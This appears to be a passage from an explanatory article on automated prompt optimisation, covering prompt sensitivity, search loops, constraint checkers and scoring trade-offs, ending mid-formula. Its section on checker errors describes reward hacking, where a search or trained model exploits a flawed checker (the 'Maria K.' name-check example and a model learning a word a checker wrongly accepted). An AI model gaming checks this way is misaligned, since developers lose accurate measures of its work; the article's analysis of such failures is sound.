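# Automated prompt optimisation for steering language-model outputs toward constraints

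## Prompts as text that a program can search

Automated prompt optimisation methods use a program, rather than a person, to revise a language model's instructions. The program runs the model under several versions of the instructions, scores the outputs and keeps the version with the best score. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. Developers use these methods to raise accuracy on tasks such as mathematics and to make outputs meet constraints that ordinary code can check, such as a file format, a length limit or a ban on certain words. Because code can score outputs against such constraints, the whole cycle can run without a person.

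A prompt is the text that a language model receives before it produces an output. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides it into an instruction, which describes the task, and optional examples, which pair inputs with the outputs the developer wants. The model also receives the current input, such as a customer's question. A search varies the instruction and the examples, which otherwise stay the same from one input to the next. Some methods instead optimise a "soft prompt", a string of numerical vectors placed before the input. This usually requires access to the model's internals, and people can't read the result. A text prompt works with any model behind a commercial interface.

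A constructed example, invented for illustration, makes the problem concrete. A courier company wants a language model to summarise its delivery records. Each summary must be a JSON object (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data that other programs can read) with exactly three fields, `status`, `time` and `note`. It must contain at most 50 words, and it must leave out the customer's name. One record reads: "Parcel for Maria Keller. 3 March, 14:10. Nobody home, left with neighbour at no. 12. Box dented." An acceptable output would be:

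`{"status": "delivered", "time": "3 March, 14:10", "note": "Left with neighbour at no. 12. Box dented."}`

The company's first prompt is "Summarise this delivery record as JSON." With this prompt, the model might add a friendly sentence before the JSON, which would break the program that reads it. It might also mention Maria Keller in the note.

### Why the wording matters

Two prompts that mean the same thing to a person can produce quite different results. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews measurements of this effect. Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between equivalent versions. Cao and colleagues found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, and the gap was no smaller than for the 7-billion-parameter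 version. These models are now old. In Sadrieh's own experiments on four models, a single wording was rarely the best or the worst on every input. The interaction between wording and input accounted for 54% of the per-example variation on average. A revised prompt can therefore improve some outputs and worsen others, so it must be scored over many inputs to determine whether it helps overall.

These differences can come from the wording itself rather than from the randomness with which language models usually pick their words. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models for a ranked list of twenty genes from identical data, using two similar wordings. For some models, each wording gave very stable lists over repeated runs, but the lists from the two wordings had almost nothing in common.

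The cause is less settled. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, treat the model as a function from the prompt's internal representation $h$ to the log probability of the next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For two wordings whose representations differ by $\Delta h$, a first-order approximation gives

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \;\lesssim\; \|\nabla_h \log \pi\| \cdot \|\Delta h\|$$

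The left side is the difference in log probability, and the first factor on the right measures how steeply that probability responds to changes in $h$. In an image classifier, most of the layers pull members of the same class together. Liu and Chu found that language models instead push prompts with the same meaning apart. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance $\|\Delta h\|$ grew from near 0 in the first layers to about 70. A large distance raises the upper bound on the difference in log probability but doesn't guarantee a large difference, so they also made the two representations coincide at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity. Their largest model had 4 billion parameters, and how well the explanation applies to much bigger models is an open question.

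Constraints that code can check show the same effect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with checkable requirements such as word limits. GPT-5, the most reliable model in the comparison, met the requirements on 95.9% of the original prompts. When the original and three rephrasings all had to pass, the figure was 90.4%, and it was 78.4% for sets of ten related prompts, some of which carried an extra requirement or a changed limit. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a set of prompts has more chances to fail than a single prompt. That makes it harder to explain the paper's pilot experiment with the smaller model Qwen3-8B, where changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many cases fail, even though any answer within the first limit also meets the second.

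Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to some of this evidence in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models under twelve prompt templates and argue that much of the measured sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which marks a right answer wrong because of how the model phrased it. On one multiple-choice science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a second language model judged whether the answers were right in substance, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The more dramatic accuracy gaps are therefore probably exaggerated. The objection applies less when the format is itself the requirement, because strict scoring then measures what the developer cares about. The courier company's program, for example, cannot use a summary it cannot parse, even if the content is right.

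### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

Further training could also teach a model to write proper delivery summaries, but one reason to search over prompts instead is that it can take far fewer runs. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, point out that reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to raise a score, typically takes tens of thousands of rollouts (scored runs of the system) to fit a new task. Their prompt optimiser, GEPA, beat a common reinforcement-learning method by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. GEPA's developers ran that comparison themselves, but the difference in rollouts could be much smaller than they reported and still favour prompt search.

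Users often cannot change a model's weights. Many of the strongest models are available only through their owner's interface, and the owner decides whether customers may train them. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples) to organisations that had never used it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing customers lose the ability to start new training jobs on 6 January 2027, though their finished models will run until OpenAI retires the base model. This is one company's policy, and anyone can still train a model whose weights are public. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, also describe cases in which training is possible but unsuitable, such as fraud detection that needs hourly updates, or medical work where privacy rules forbid retraining on patients' data.

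Sadrieh notes that developers must repeat prompt search whenever the task changes, and that the search leaves the model as sensitive to wording as before.

### The objective

Agrawal and colleagues state the optimisation problem for prompts and weights together. With the weights fixed, and in simpler notation, it becomes:

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(M(p,x),\,m)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{rollouts used} \le B$$

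Here $p$ is a candidate, or one version of the prompt. $M$ is the task model, the language model whose outputs the developer wants to steer, and $M(p,x)$ is its output for input $x$ with prompt $p$. The function $s$ returns a score between 0 and 1, and $m$ is the information about the input needed for scoring. In the delivery example, $m$ is the customer's name, because a program needs the name to check that it is absent. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use, and $B$ is the rollout budget. The goal is to find the prompt with the highest average score on future inputs while running the model at most $B$ times.

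Two features of this problem shape every method for solving it. First, nobody can compute the average over future inputs, so the search has to estimate it from a sample. Li and colleagues' version of the formula therefore averages over a validation set, a fixed collection of examples for comparing candidates. Second, the search space is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of twenty tokens, and a budget of a few thousand rollouts is enough to test only a handful of them properly. Success depends almost entirely on proposing good candidates, so most current methods use a language model, called the optimiser model, to propose them.

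### The common loop

Suppose the courier company has 300 delivery records and splits them evenly into three sets. It learns from failures on the training set, chooses between candidate prompts on the validation set, and leaves the test set untouched until the end. A typical search then goes as follows, with made-up numbers.

1. A person writes the seed prompt, "Summarise this delivery record as JSON." The program runs it on the 100 validation records to get a starting score.
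2. The program runs the task model under the current prompt on ten training records.
3. A checker, which is a program that decides whether an output satisfies a constraint, goes through the ten outputs. It rejects seven: four have a sentence outside the JSON, and three contain the customer's name.
4. The optimiser model receives the prompt together with the failed outputs and writes a new candidate: "Return only a JSON object with the fields status, time and note. Use at most 50 words. Write 'the customer' in place of any name."
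5. The program tries the candidate on the same ten records. If the score improves, it runs the candidate on all 100 validation records and adds it to the pool.
6. The program picks a prompt from the pool and repeats steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out. The winner is the candidate with the highest validation average.
7. The program runs the winner once on the test set, and that score is the one to report.

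The small trial in step 5, which GEPA also uses, saves a good deal of money because a candidate that fails it uses only 20 rollouts, while one that goes on to the validation set uses 120. A budget of 2,000 rollouts therefore covers about fifteen candidates if all of them pass the trial, and many more if most fail. The separate test set is needed because the winner's validation score overstates how good it is. Among many candidates, some score well by luck, and picking the highest score favours them.

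One language model can serve as both task model and optimiser model. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini for both. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) used GPT-5 to write prompts for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. Using the larger model only as the optimiser makes economic sense, because the optimiser runs once per candidate prompt, while the task model runs on every record.

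The loop does not guarantee a better prompt. Krazius and colleagues ran their optimiser for three rounds on each of six reasoning and fact-checking datasets, giving it 100, 200 or 300 examples split evenly between training and validation. On 200 separate test questions per dataset, the optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.25%, while the starting prompts averaged 74.5%. Three rounds is a short search, and the starting prompts already specified the answer format, so the easiest changes may have been made before the search began. The courier company's seed prompt leaves far more room for improvement.

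### Where the score comes from

The loop works with any source of scores. A person can rate or compare outputs, which captures preferences that nobody has managed to write down, but this is slow and expensive. An LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs, is much faster and can assess meaning, but it makes mistakes. A checker applies a fixed rule, so it always gives the same result for the same output, but it only works for requirements stated precisely enough to program.

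Researchers have built prompt optimisers on each of these. *REprompt* (2026) cites one study that used only human preferences and another in which a judge compared pairs of outputs from different prompts. In the delivery example, a checker can test all three constraints but not whether the note is a useful summary.

### One reusable prompt or one request

The company in the example wants a single prompt for all future records. It runs the search once, and the resulting prompt has to work on records that the search never used. A program can also rewrite the prompt for a single request, or search for a good answer to a single problem while the user waits. Agrawal and colleagues report promising results from using GEPA for this kind of search to optimise code. Generalisation hardly matters there, because only the current output counts, but the search has to run again for each request, and scoring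 has to be available while it runs.

If a checker is available at that moment, a simpler option is to draw several outputs under the same prompt and keep one that passes. Dong and colleagues compared several remedies for unreliable instruction-following and found that a version of this, parallel sampling with rejection, was the most effective. With it, the small Qwen3-4B outperformed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the best open model in their comparison. The main advantage of a reusable prompt over sampling is that it needs one run per request instead of several.

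### A short history

The early methods searched for individual tokens. AutoPrompt, published in 2020, used a model's gradients to pick tokens that made the wanted answer more probable, so it needed access to the weights, and its prompts often read as gibberish. APE, from 2022, has a language model generate whole instructions and keeps the one with the best accuracy on held-out data, according to *PRISM* (2026), a paper on conversational systems for businesses. In 2023, OPRO showed the optimiser model its earlier prompts with their scores, and Promptbreeder evolved populations of prompts by mutation and selection. In ProTeGi, from the same year, a language model writes feedback on what went wrong. Cui and colleagues describe this feedback as playing the part that a gradient plays in ordinary training, and say the search keeps several promising revisions at once. DSPy, also from 2023, extended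 optimisation to pipelines of several model calls, with a score that the developer writes as code. GEPA, from 2025, gives the optimiser model the full record of a run, including details such as compiler error messages, whereas earlier methods had often reduced that record to a single number.

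## Turning a constraint into a feedback signal

When the goal is to meet a constraint, the score for each candidate prompt comes from a checker. Some checkers are a few lines of code that count words, while others can prove that a program behaves correctly on every input. Stronger checkers need a more precise statement of the constraint, and some can run out of time before they reach a verdict. The developer also has to decide how to combine the verdicts into the single score that the search tries to improve.

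### Checks on text

The simplest checker treats the output as a string of characters. To enforce the courier company's word limit, a program splits the summary at the spaces, counts the pieces and returns a pass if there are at most 50. A pass proves that the text has the property the code measures, but not that the summary is accurate.

IFEval, the benchmark that Dong and colleagues extended, consists of checks like this. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as including a keyword, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Each prompt contains at least one. Even these checks have awkward cases. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model bolds that line, the asterisks that mark bold type make a plain string comparison fail.

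IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, the program also tries versions of the output without the asterisks, the first line and the last line, in every combination, and accepts the output if any version passes. This raised the share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every instruction from 76.9% to 79.3% in 2023. Loose scoring removes some false alarms but can also miss real violations, since an answer that exceeds its word limit may pass once its first line is removed. Loose scoring would be a mistake for the courier company, because the friendly sentence before the JSON breaks its software, and a loose check could pass the output after removing that sentence.

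Many models now do well on IFEval, but Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most of them have overfitted to its 25 constraint types. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on it. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, lists a top score of 83.3% for Grok 4.3, with the next two models less than half a point behind. Old results on either benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how much a better prompt could help a current model.

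Some rules are hard to turn into code. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system that converts a user's corrections to a coding agent (a model that writes and edits software) into automatic checks. In a trial with 31 rules, 19 were impossible to judge reliably from the events the system could observe, and the system correctly wrote no checks for them. It wrote checks for 11 of the other 12, and 8 of those passed every validation case. The courier company's rule about names is easy to check because the delivery record contains the name. A rule such as "leave out anything that could identify the customer" would be much harder to check, since a house number or a job title might be enough to identify someone.

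### Schemas, compilers and tests

A schema validator checks a structured output against a schema, which lists the required fields, their types and their allowed values. It returns either a pass or a list of errors with their locations, such as a missing `time` field. The company's schema could require exactly three text fields and restrict `status` to "delivered", "returned" or "lost". A pass then proves that the output has the fields the company's program needs, although "delivered" may still be the wrong status for that parcel. *FireBench* (2026) tests models on strict formats and fixed orderings of this kind for business software, on the grounds that IFEval's constraints are mostly surface-level.

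When the output is a program, a compiler can check it and return either a runnable program or error messages, usually with line numbers. A type checker, which is often part of the compiler, looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as multiplying a date by a name. A pass proves that the code follows the rules of the language and that its data types fit together, but the program can still do the wrong thing, such as charge every customer double. Developers can add checks for what compilers don't cover. *SWE-IF* (2025), for example, pairs instructions about coding style, documentation, error handling and permitted libraries with programs that return a pass or a fail for each.

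A test runs the program on an input and compares the result with the expected one, and a failed test usually reports both values. A pass proves only that the program gave the right result on that input. How much this matters depends on how well the tests cover the possible inputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors in reinforcement learning, cites an experiment that multiplied the number of tests in HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, by 80. Models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%, because many incorrect programs had passed the original tests.

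### Proving a property for every case

A program verifier tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenJML, a verifier for Java. The specification has a precondition, which states what must be true before a method runs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it returns. OpenJML turns the code and the specification into logical statements to prove and passes them to an SMT solver.

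An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a logical formula about numbers, lists and similar objects and searches for values that make it true. To prove that a property always holds, the verifier gives the solver the property's negation. Suppose the courier company's program charges 5 euros plus 2 euros per kilogram, and the specification states that a parcel of up to 20 kg never costs more than 45 euros. The solver then looks for a weight $w$ such that

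$$0 \le w \le 20 \quad\text{and}\quad 5 + 2w > 45$$

No such weight exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", and the property holds for every weight in the range. If the specification covered parcels of up to 25 kg, the solver could return the counterexample $w = 21$, for which the fee is 47 euros. That counterexample gives an optimiser model much more information than the word "failed".

A pass covers all permitted inputs and all paths through the code, but only for the property the specification states. In one of Misu and colleagues' examples, a language model wrote a specification for a method that swaps the case of a letter. OpenJML accepted the specification, although it required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter. A method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also have met that requirement.

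A failed proof is also ambiguous, because the solver may have stopped without reaching an answer. Misu and colleagues therefore run two proofs in parallel, one for the property and one for its negation, and accept a verdict only if one succeeds. If neither does within 300 seconds, they record the check as undecided and leave it out of the average. Excluding undecided checks could reward outputs too convoluted for the solver to resolve, so they also count a specification as failing on a measure when none of its checks produced a verdict.

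An SMT solver can also combine simpler checks. The courier company might add a rule that if the parcel was damaged, the note must mention the damage. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate instructions into a logical formula that links individual constraints with "and", "or", "not" and "if". The language model writes a Python check for each constraint about format or wording, and a question for an LLM judge for each constraint about meaning. The solver Z3 then checks whether the results satisfy the whole formula, and the system reports which constraint failed and why. A pass is weaker than one from a program verifier because, although Z3 combines the results correctly, the language model may have overlooked a constraint or written a faulty check.

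Model checkers handle constraints on the order of events. They take a model of a system, meaning a list of its possible states and the moves between them, and a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LAD-VF*, used the model checker NuSMV on driving plans that GPT-4o had written for a robot. One of their rules was

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{Pedestrian} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,(\text{Action} = \text{Stop}))$$

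Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later moment", so whenever the robot detects a pedestrian, it must eventually stop. The checker covers every sequence of states that the model allows, including endless ones. If one breaks the rule, the checker can return it as a counterexample. A pass proves that the modelled plan obeys the rule in all circumstances that the model includes, but these may not include a camera failing to detect the pedestrian. The formula also sets no deadline, so a plan that stops the robot a minute later would pass.

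### Counting failures

A search usually needs a numerical score to compare candidates. Suppose the company runs a candidate on ten delivery records and checks each summary against its three rules on JSON format, word count and names. If six of the 30 checks fail, the violation rate (the share of individual checks that fail) is 6/30, or 0.20.

The company may care more about the all-pass rate, the share of summaries that satisfy every rule at once. The violation rate doesn't determine it. If six summaries fail one rule each, only four are acceptable, and the all-pass rate is 40%. If two summaries fail all three rules, the other eight are acceptable, and the rate is 80%. In general, when every output faces the same $k$ rules and the violation rate is $v$,

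$$\max(0,\,1-kv) \;\le\; \text{all-pass rate} \;\le\; 1-v$$

The gap between compliance with individual rules and compliance with all of them widens as the number of rules grows. With ten rules, if 5% of individual rule checks fail, between 50% and 95% of outputs could satisfy every rule. On IFEval, Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions under strict scoring but satisfied all the instructions in only 76.9% of prompts.

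The two measures can also rank prompts differently. One candidate might have six failures spread over six summaries, while another has seven concentrated in three. The first has the lower violation rate, at 0.20 against 0.23, but its all-pass rate is only 40%, against 70% for the second. If the company discards every summary that breaks a rule, it should choose the second.

That is a good reason to judge the final prompt by its all-pass rate, but the same measure can be a poor guide during the search. Suppose that under the seed prompt every summary contains both an extra sentence and the customer's name. A new candidate removes all the names but leaves the extra sentences. The all-pass rate is 0% for both prompts, so it gives no basis for keeping the new one, and it may not rise until a single step fixes both problems. The violation rate does reflect the improvement, falling from 2/3 to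 1/3. Gupta and Joshi describe the same difficulty in a common form of reinforcement learning, where a group of responses that all receive the same reward provides no training signal.

In *Enhancing LLM Instruction Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much detailed scores contribute. In their system, an LLM judge scores each constraint from 0 to 10, and a second model uses the scores and the outputs to decide which constraint to reword. When they withheld the scores, the share of prompts that improved fell from 41.1% to 38.1% with Mixtral-8x7B as the task model, and from 35.2% to 34.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. They call the scores crucial, but a fall of three points or less suggests that the second model could work out most of what it needed from the outputs.

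Partial credit can also reflect how serious a failure is. Misu and colleagues used GEPA to improve prompts for writing Java specifications, and gave each output one of four scores:

| Result from the verifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified | 1.0 |
| One verification error, no syntax errors | 0.3 |
| Two or more verification errors, no syntax errors | 0.1 |
| A syntax error, or no result | 0.0 |

This scale helps when failures come in stages. The verifier can't test the meaning of a specification until its syntax is correct, so a candidate that fixes the syntax has made progress even if nothing verifies yet. The choice of values still matters, because the average can rank a prompt that never succeeds above one that sometimes does. A prompt that produces four outputs with one verification error each averages 0.30, while a prompt that produces one verified output and three syntax errors averages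 0.25. The first prompt may be a better starting point for further edits, but it would be a poor final result.

Weights can also differ between rules. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues multiply the result of each check by a weight and add up the products. The courier company could give a leaked name a weight of 5 and an excessive word count a weight of 1. Two leaked names would then count as much as ten summaries that are too long. If the company would not accept such a trade at any ratio, it needs a separate limit on leaked names, because with any finite weight, enough small improvements can outweigh a serious failure.

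### Combining constraints with quality

Optimising only for the constraints can make the outputs worse in other ways. An empty note, for instance, satisfies a word limit. Pyatkin and colleagues measured this kind of decline when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with rewards for passing constraint checks. Its scores on IFEval and IFBench rose sharply, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell by more than a third.

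They then tried a joint score. An output that passed the constraint check gained an extra 1 point if a separate quality model rated it above a threshold, and lost 0.5 points otherwise. An output that failed the check got no credit for quality. The figures below show the model before and after training with each kind of reward.

| Training reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
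| None (starting model) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint checks and quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The joint score restored most of the lost quality but erased more than three-quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of reward, and their results leave plenty of room for a better combination. The experiment changed the model's weights, but a developer searching over prompts must also decide how to trade one score against the other.

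A penalty makes the trade explicit. Let $Q(p)$ be the average quality of the outputs under prompt $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $V(p)$ be the violation rate. The search maximises

$$J(p) = Q(p) - \lambda V(p)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much quality the developer would give up to avoid violations. Suppose prompt A has a quality of 0.90 and a violation rate of 0.10, while prompt B has a quality of 0.80 and a violation rate of 0.02. Their scores are $0.90 - 0.10\lambda$ and $0.80 - 0.02\lambda$, which are equal when

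$$\lambda = \frac{0.90 - 0.80}{0.10 - 0.02} = 1.25$$

The search chooses A when $\lambda$ is below 1.25 and B when it is above. At $\lambda = 1$, for example, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.78, while at $\lambda = 2$, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.76. The choice of prompt therefore depends on $\lambda$, but few developers could say whether their own value is closer to 1 or to 2.

It's often easier to set a cap, such as "no more than 5% violations", and maximise quality among the candidates that meet it. With a 5% cap, B wins because A doesn't qualify. A cap can also select good compromises that a penalty never would. For example, suppose prompt C has a quality of 0.84 and a violation rate of 0.07. Under the penalty, A beats C whenever $\lambda$ is below 2, and B beats C whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.8, so no value of $\lambda$ selects C, but an 8% cap does.

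At the start of a search, every candidate may exceed the cap, so the search needs another way to rank them, such as by fewest violations. An average can also hide a serious failure. If 15% of the summaries leak a name and none breaks the other two rules, the average violation rate across the three rules is exactly 5%. A separate cap for each rule would catch this.

A developer can instead limit the loss in average quality and try to improve the worst case. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and financial questions in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*. They used a pool of 55 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) in each field and grouped the questions by features such as language and the user's apparent knowledge of the subject. An LLM judge scored the answers for three kinds of fault. The method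 minimises the fault score of the worst combination of group and fault, while keeping the average no more than 0.5% worse than the best average any single prompt achieves. Compared with no added prompt, this reduced the worst score by 13.7% and the average score by 13.1%, averaged over five models and both fields.

Xu and colleagues' method can also return a weighted mixture of prompts. If the company mixed A and B this way, using A for a randomly chosen 37.5% of its records and B for the rest, the expected violation rate would be exactly 5% and the expected quality would be 0.8375. That meets the cap with better quality than B alone, but only on average, since 10% of the summaries from A would still contain violations.

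The developer can also postpone the decision until the end of the search, when the available trade-offs are visible. Until then, the search keeps the whole Pareto set, which contains every candidate that no other candidate beats on one measure without losing on the other. A, B and C all belong to it. A prompt with a quality of 0.78 and a violation rate of 0.05 doesn't, because B is better on both measures. According to Misu and colleagues, GEPA also combines lessons from a Pareto set of its attempts when it proposes new prompts.

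### When the checker is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the checker's verdicts are correct. Two kinds of error are possible. The checker can miss a real violation, or it can raise a false alarm about an output that complies. If the true violation rate is $v$, the checker misses a share $m$ of the violations, and it raises a false alarm on a share $f$ of the compliant cases, then

$$\text{measured rate} = v(1-m) + (1-v)f$$

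Suppose the courier company's name check looks only for the customer's full name. It misses 45% of the summaries that reveal the name, because they use a first name or a misspelling, and it wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the true violation rate for this rule is 0.10, the measured rate is $0.10 \times 0.55 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.073$, about a quarter below the true rate.

Rearranging the formula gives $f + (1-m-f)\,v$. When the error rates are the same for every prompt, the checker shrinks every difference between prompts by the factor $1-m-f$, which is 0.53 here. Gupta and Joshi find the same factor in the theory of reinforcement learning with faulty checkers, where it slows learning. As long as the factor is positive, the prompt with fewer true violations still has the lower expected measured rate. However, to distinguish prompts with true rates of 0.10 and 0.02 equally reliably, the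 search needs roughly three times as many checks as an error-free checker would require.

Even this uniform error can change the result when quality is part of the score. If all of A's and B's violations were of this kind, their measured rates would be 0.073 and about 0.031 instead of 0.10 and 0.02. The value of $\lambda$ at which the choice switches from A to B would rise from 1.25 to about 2.4. A company that had chosen $\lambda = 2$ would therefore get prompt A, although it would prefer B given the true rates.

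Which error is more common depends on the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematical answers mostly reject correct answers in unexpected notation, while software tests tend to accept incorrect programs. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false alarms and no misses, while a language model produced 16.2% false alarms and 33.6% misses. They also report an exception for software tests. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak ones, 61.9% of the new tests were defective, rejecting a correct solution.

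When a checker wrongly rejects good work, the error is easy to mistake for a failure of the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that developers found in their own checkers for a set of coding tasks. 24 of the defects rejected good work and 2 accepted bad work. The developers had first blamed the model in all but one case.

People usually estimate $m$ and $f$ by auditing a sample of verdicts by hand. For *CAPITU* (2026), an instruction-following benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, the developers reviewed 100 automatic verdicts. They agreed with all 53 passes and overturned 8 of the 47 failures. The checker had therefore flagged 8 of the sample's 61 compliant cases, so $f$ was about 13%. The developers conclude that their published scores are lower bounds. That is probably right, but 53 correct passes can't rule out a small miss rate.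 If 5% of all passes were wrong, a sample of 53 would still contain no wrong ones about 7% of the time.

Whether false alarms or missed violations do more harm depends on what happens next. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes checks for another model's draft. It is instructed to flag a broken rule only when certain, because a false alarm makes the next step "fix" text that was already correct. One pitfall listed in the instruction is matching "art" inside "start". A check for a customer's name could similarly match "Ann" inside "cannot". Dong and colleagues made the opposite choice when they screened new test prompts for flaws. They wanted a checker that caught nearly every flawed prompt, even if it also discarded some good ones, because they could easily generate more.

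So far the error rates have been the same for every prompt. In practice they often differ, because a checker that follows fixed rules makes its mistakes on particular kinds of output. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic when it depends on a property of the output, such as its format or a certain word, and random when it doesn't. A search can change how often such a property occurs, and so how often the checker makes a systematic error. If a candidate prompt contains the line "Refer to the customer by first name and initial", and every summary then mentions "Maria K.", the name check finds no full names. The measured violation rate drops to almost zero while the true rate rises to 100%, and the search selects this candidate because of the checker's error. Random errors don't consistently favour any prompt, and their effect on the comparison shrinks as the number of outputs grows.

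Experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey show that, in reinforcement learning, systematic errors in the reward can do far more damage than random ones. When researchers reversed the rewards for a random 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. In an experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing a certain word. The model learned to use the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when random errors affected only 30% of the rewards. A systematic flaw similar to the one in the arithmetic experiment did no damage when it worked only half the time, because the model did not exploit it.

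Those experiments trained the model's weights over many steps, and prompt search may behave differently. A search that tries fifteen candidates has far fewer chances to find a flaw. But one new line in a prompt can change every output at once, as in the "Maria K." example. Auditing the seed prompt's outputs would not reveal that problem, because the flaw has little effect until the search finds a prompt that triggers it. The developer therefore also needs to audit the winning prompt's outputs, especially those that passed.

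## Search guided by scores alone

The simplest optimisers use only the checker's score for each candidate prompt. If a prompt for the courier company scores 0.63, the optimiser model gets no information about which summaries failed or which rule they broke. This wastes information, but it lets the same method work with any kind of score, and sometimes a single number is all the developer has. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding by Elicitation*, give the examples of user satisfaction and safety-incident rates, which a company may know only as one overall figure for each version of its prompt.

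### Generate and select

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer). APE gives a language model a handful of correct input-output pairs and asks it to guess the instruction that produced the outputs. It repeats the request until it has a pool of different guesses, 50 by default, then scores each one with the task model and keeps the best.

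APE's instructions did at least as well as human-written ones on all 24 small language tasks tested, such as forming plurals. Their average accuracy, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human-written instructions. The model following the instructions was InstructGPT, which is now several generations old.

APE's main weakness is that it doesn't build on its results. If none of the first 50 candidate prompts is good, the search can't return a good one. Zhou and colleagues tried a version that asks for variations on the best candidates, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and the top score barely moved, so they left it out of the default method.

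Correct examples may not reveal the constraints. If all of the courier company's sample summaries have about 15 words, no model could infer from them that the limit is 50. The developer can avoid this problem by stating the constraints in the request for candidates.

### Showing the optimiser model past scores

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), described by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, builds on its earlier results. The optimiser model receives the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and three sample problems, and is asked to write a new instruction that scores higher. The program makes this request eight times per round, scores the new instructions and updates the list.

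On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best-known instruction OPRO found was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L answered 80.2% of the test problems correctly, compared with 71.8% for the standard "Let's think step by step." The history of scores seems to have mattered. When Yang and colleagues generated 50 instructions in a single batch, none beat the starting instruction, which scored 60.8% on the test set. Five rounds of eight instructions produced one that scored 76.3%.

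OPRO can require a great deal of compute. A default run has 200 rounds of eight candidates and scores each candidate on about 260 GSM8K problems, or roughly 400,000 rollouts in total. Much of that may be unnecessary, since one run found an instruction with 78.2% training accuracy in round 6 and took another 101 rounds to reach 80.2%. Training accuracy was also often 5 to 20 percentage points higher than test accuracy.

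The optimiser model must also work out from the scores alone what the better instructions have in common, which is hard for a weak model. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) tested the method with Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and with Gemini Pro, and its subtitle refers to "the limitations of small-scale LLMs as optimizers".

### Mutation and crossover

Evolutionary methods keep a population of prompts and breed new ones from it. In *EvoPrompt* (2023), Guo, Wang and colleagues start with a mixture of human-written and generated prompts. To choose two parents, the program draws prompt $i$ with probability

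$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j}$$

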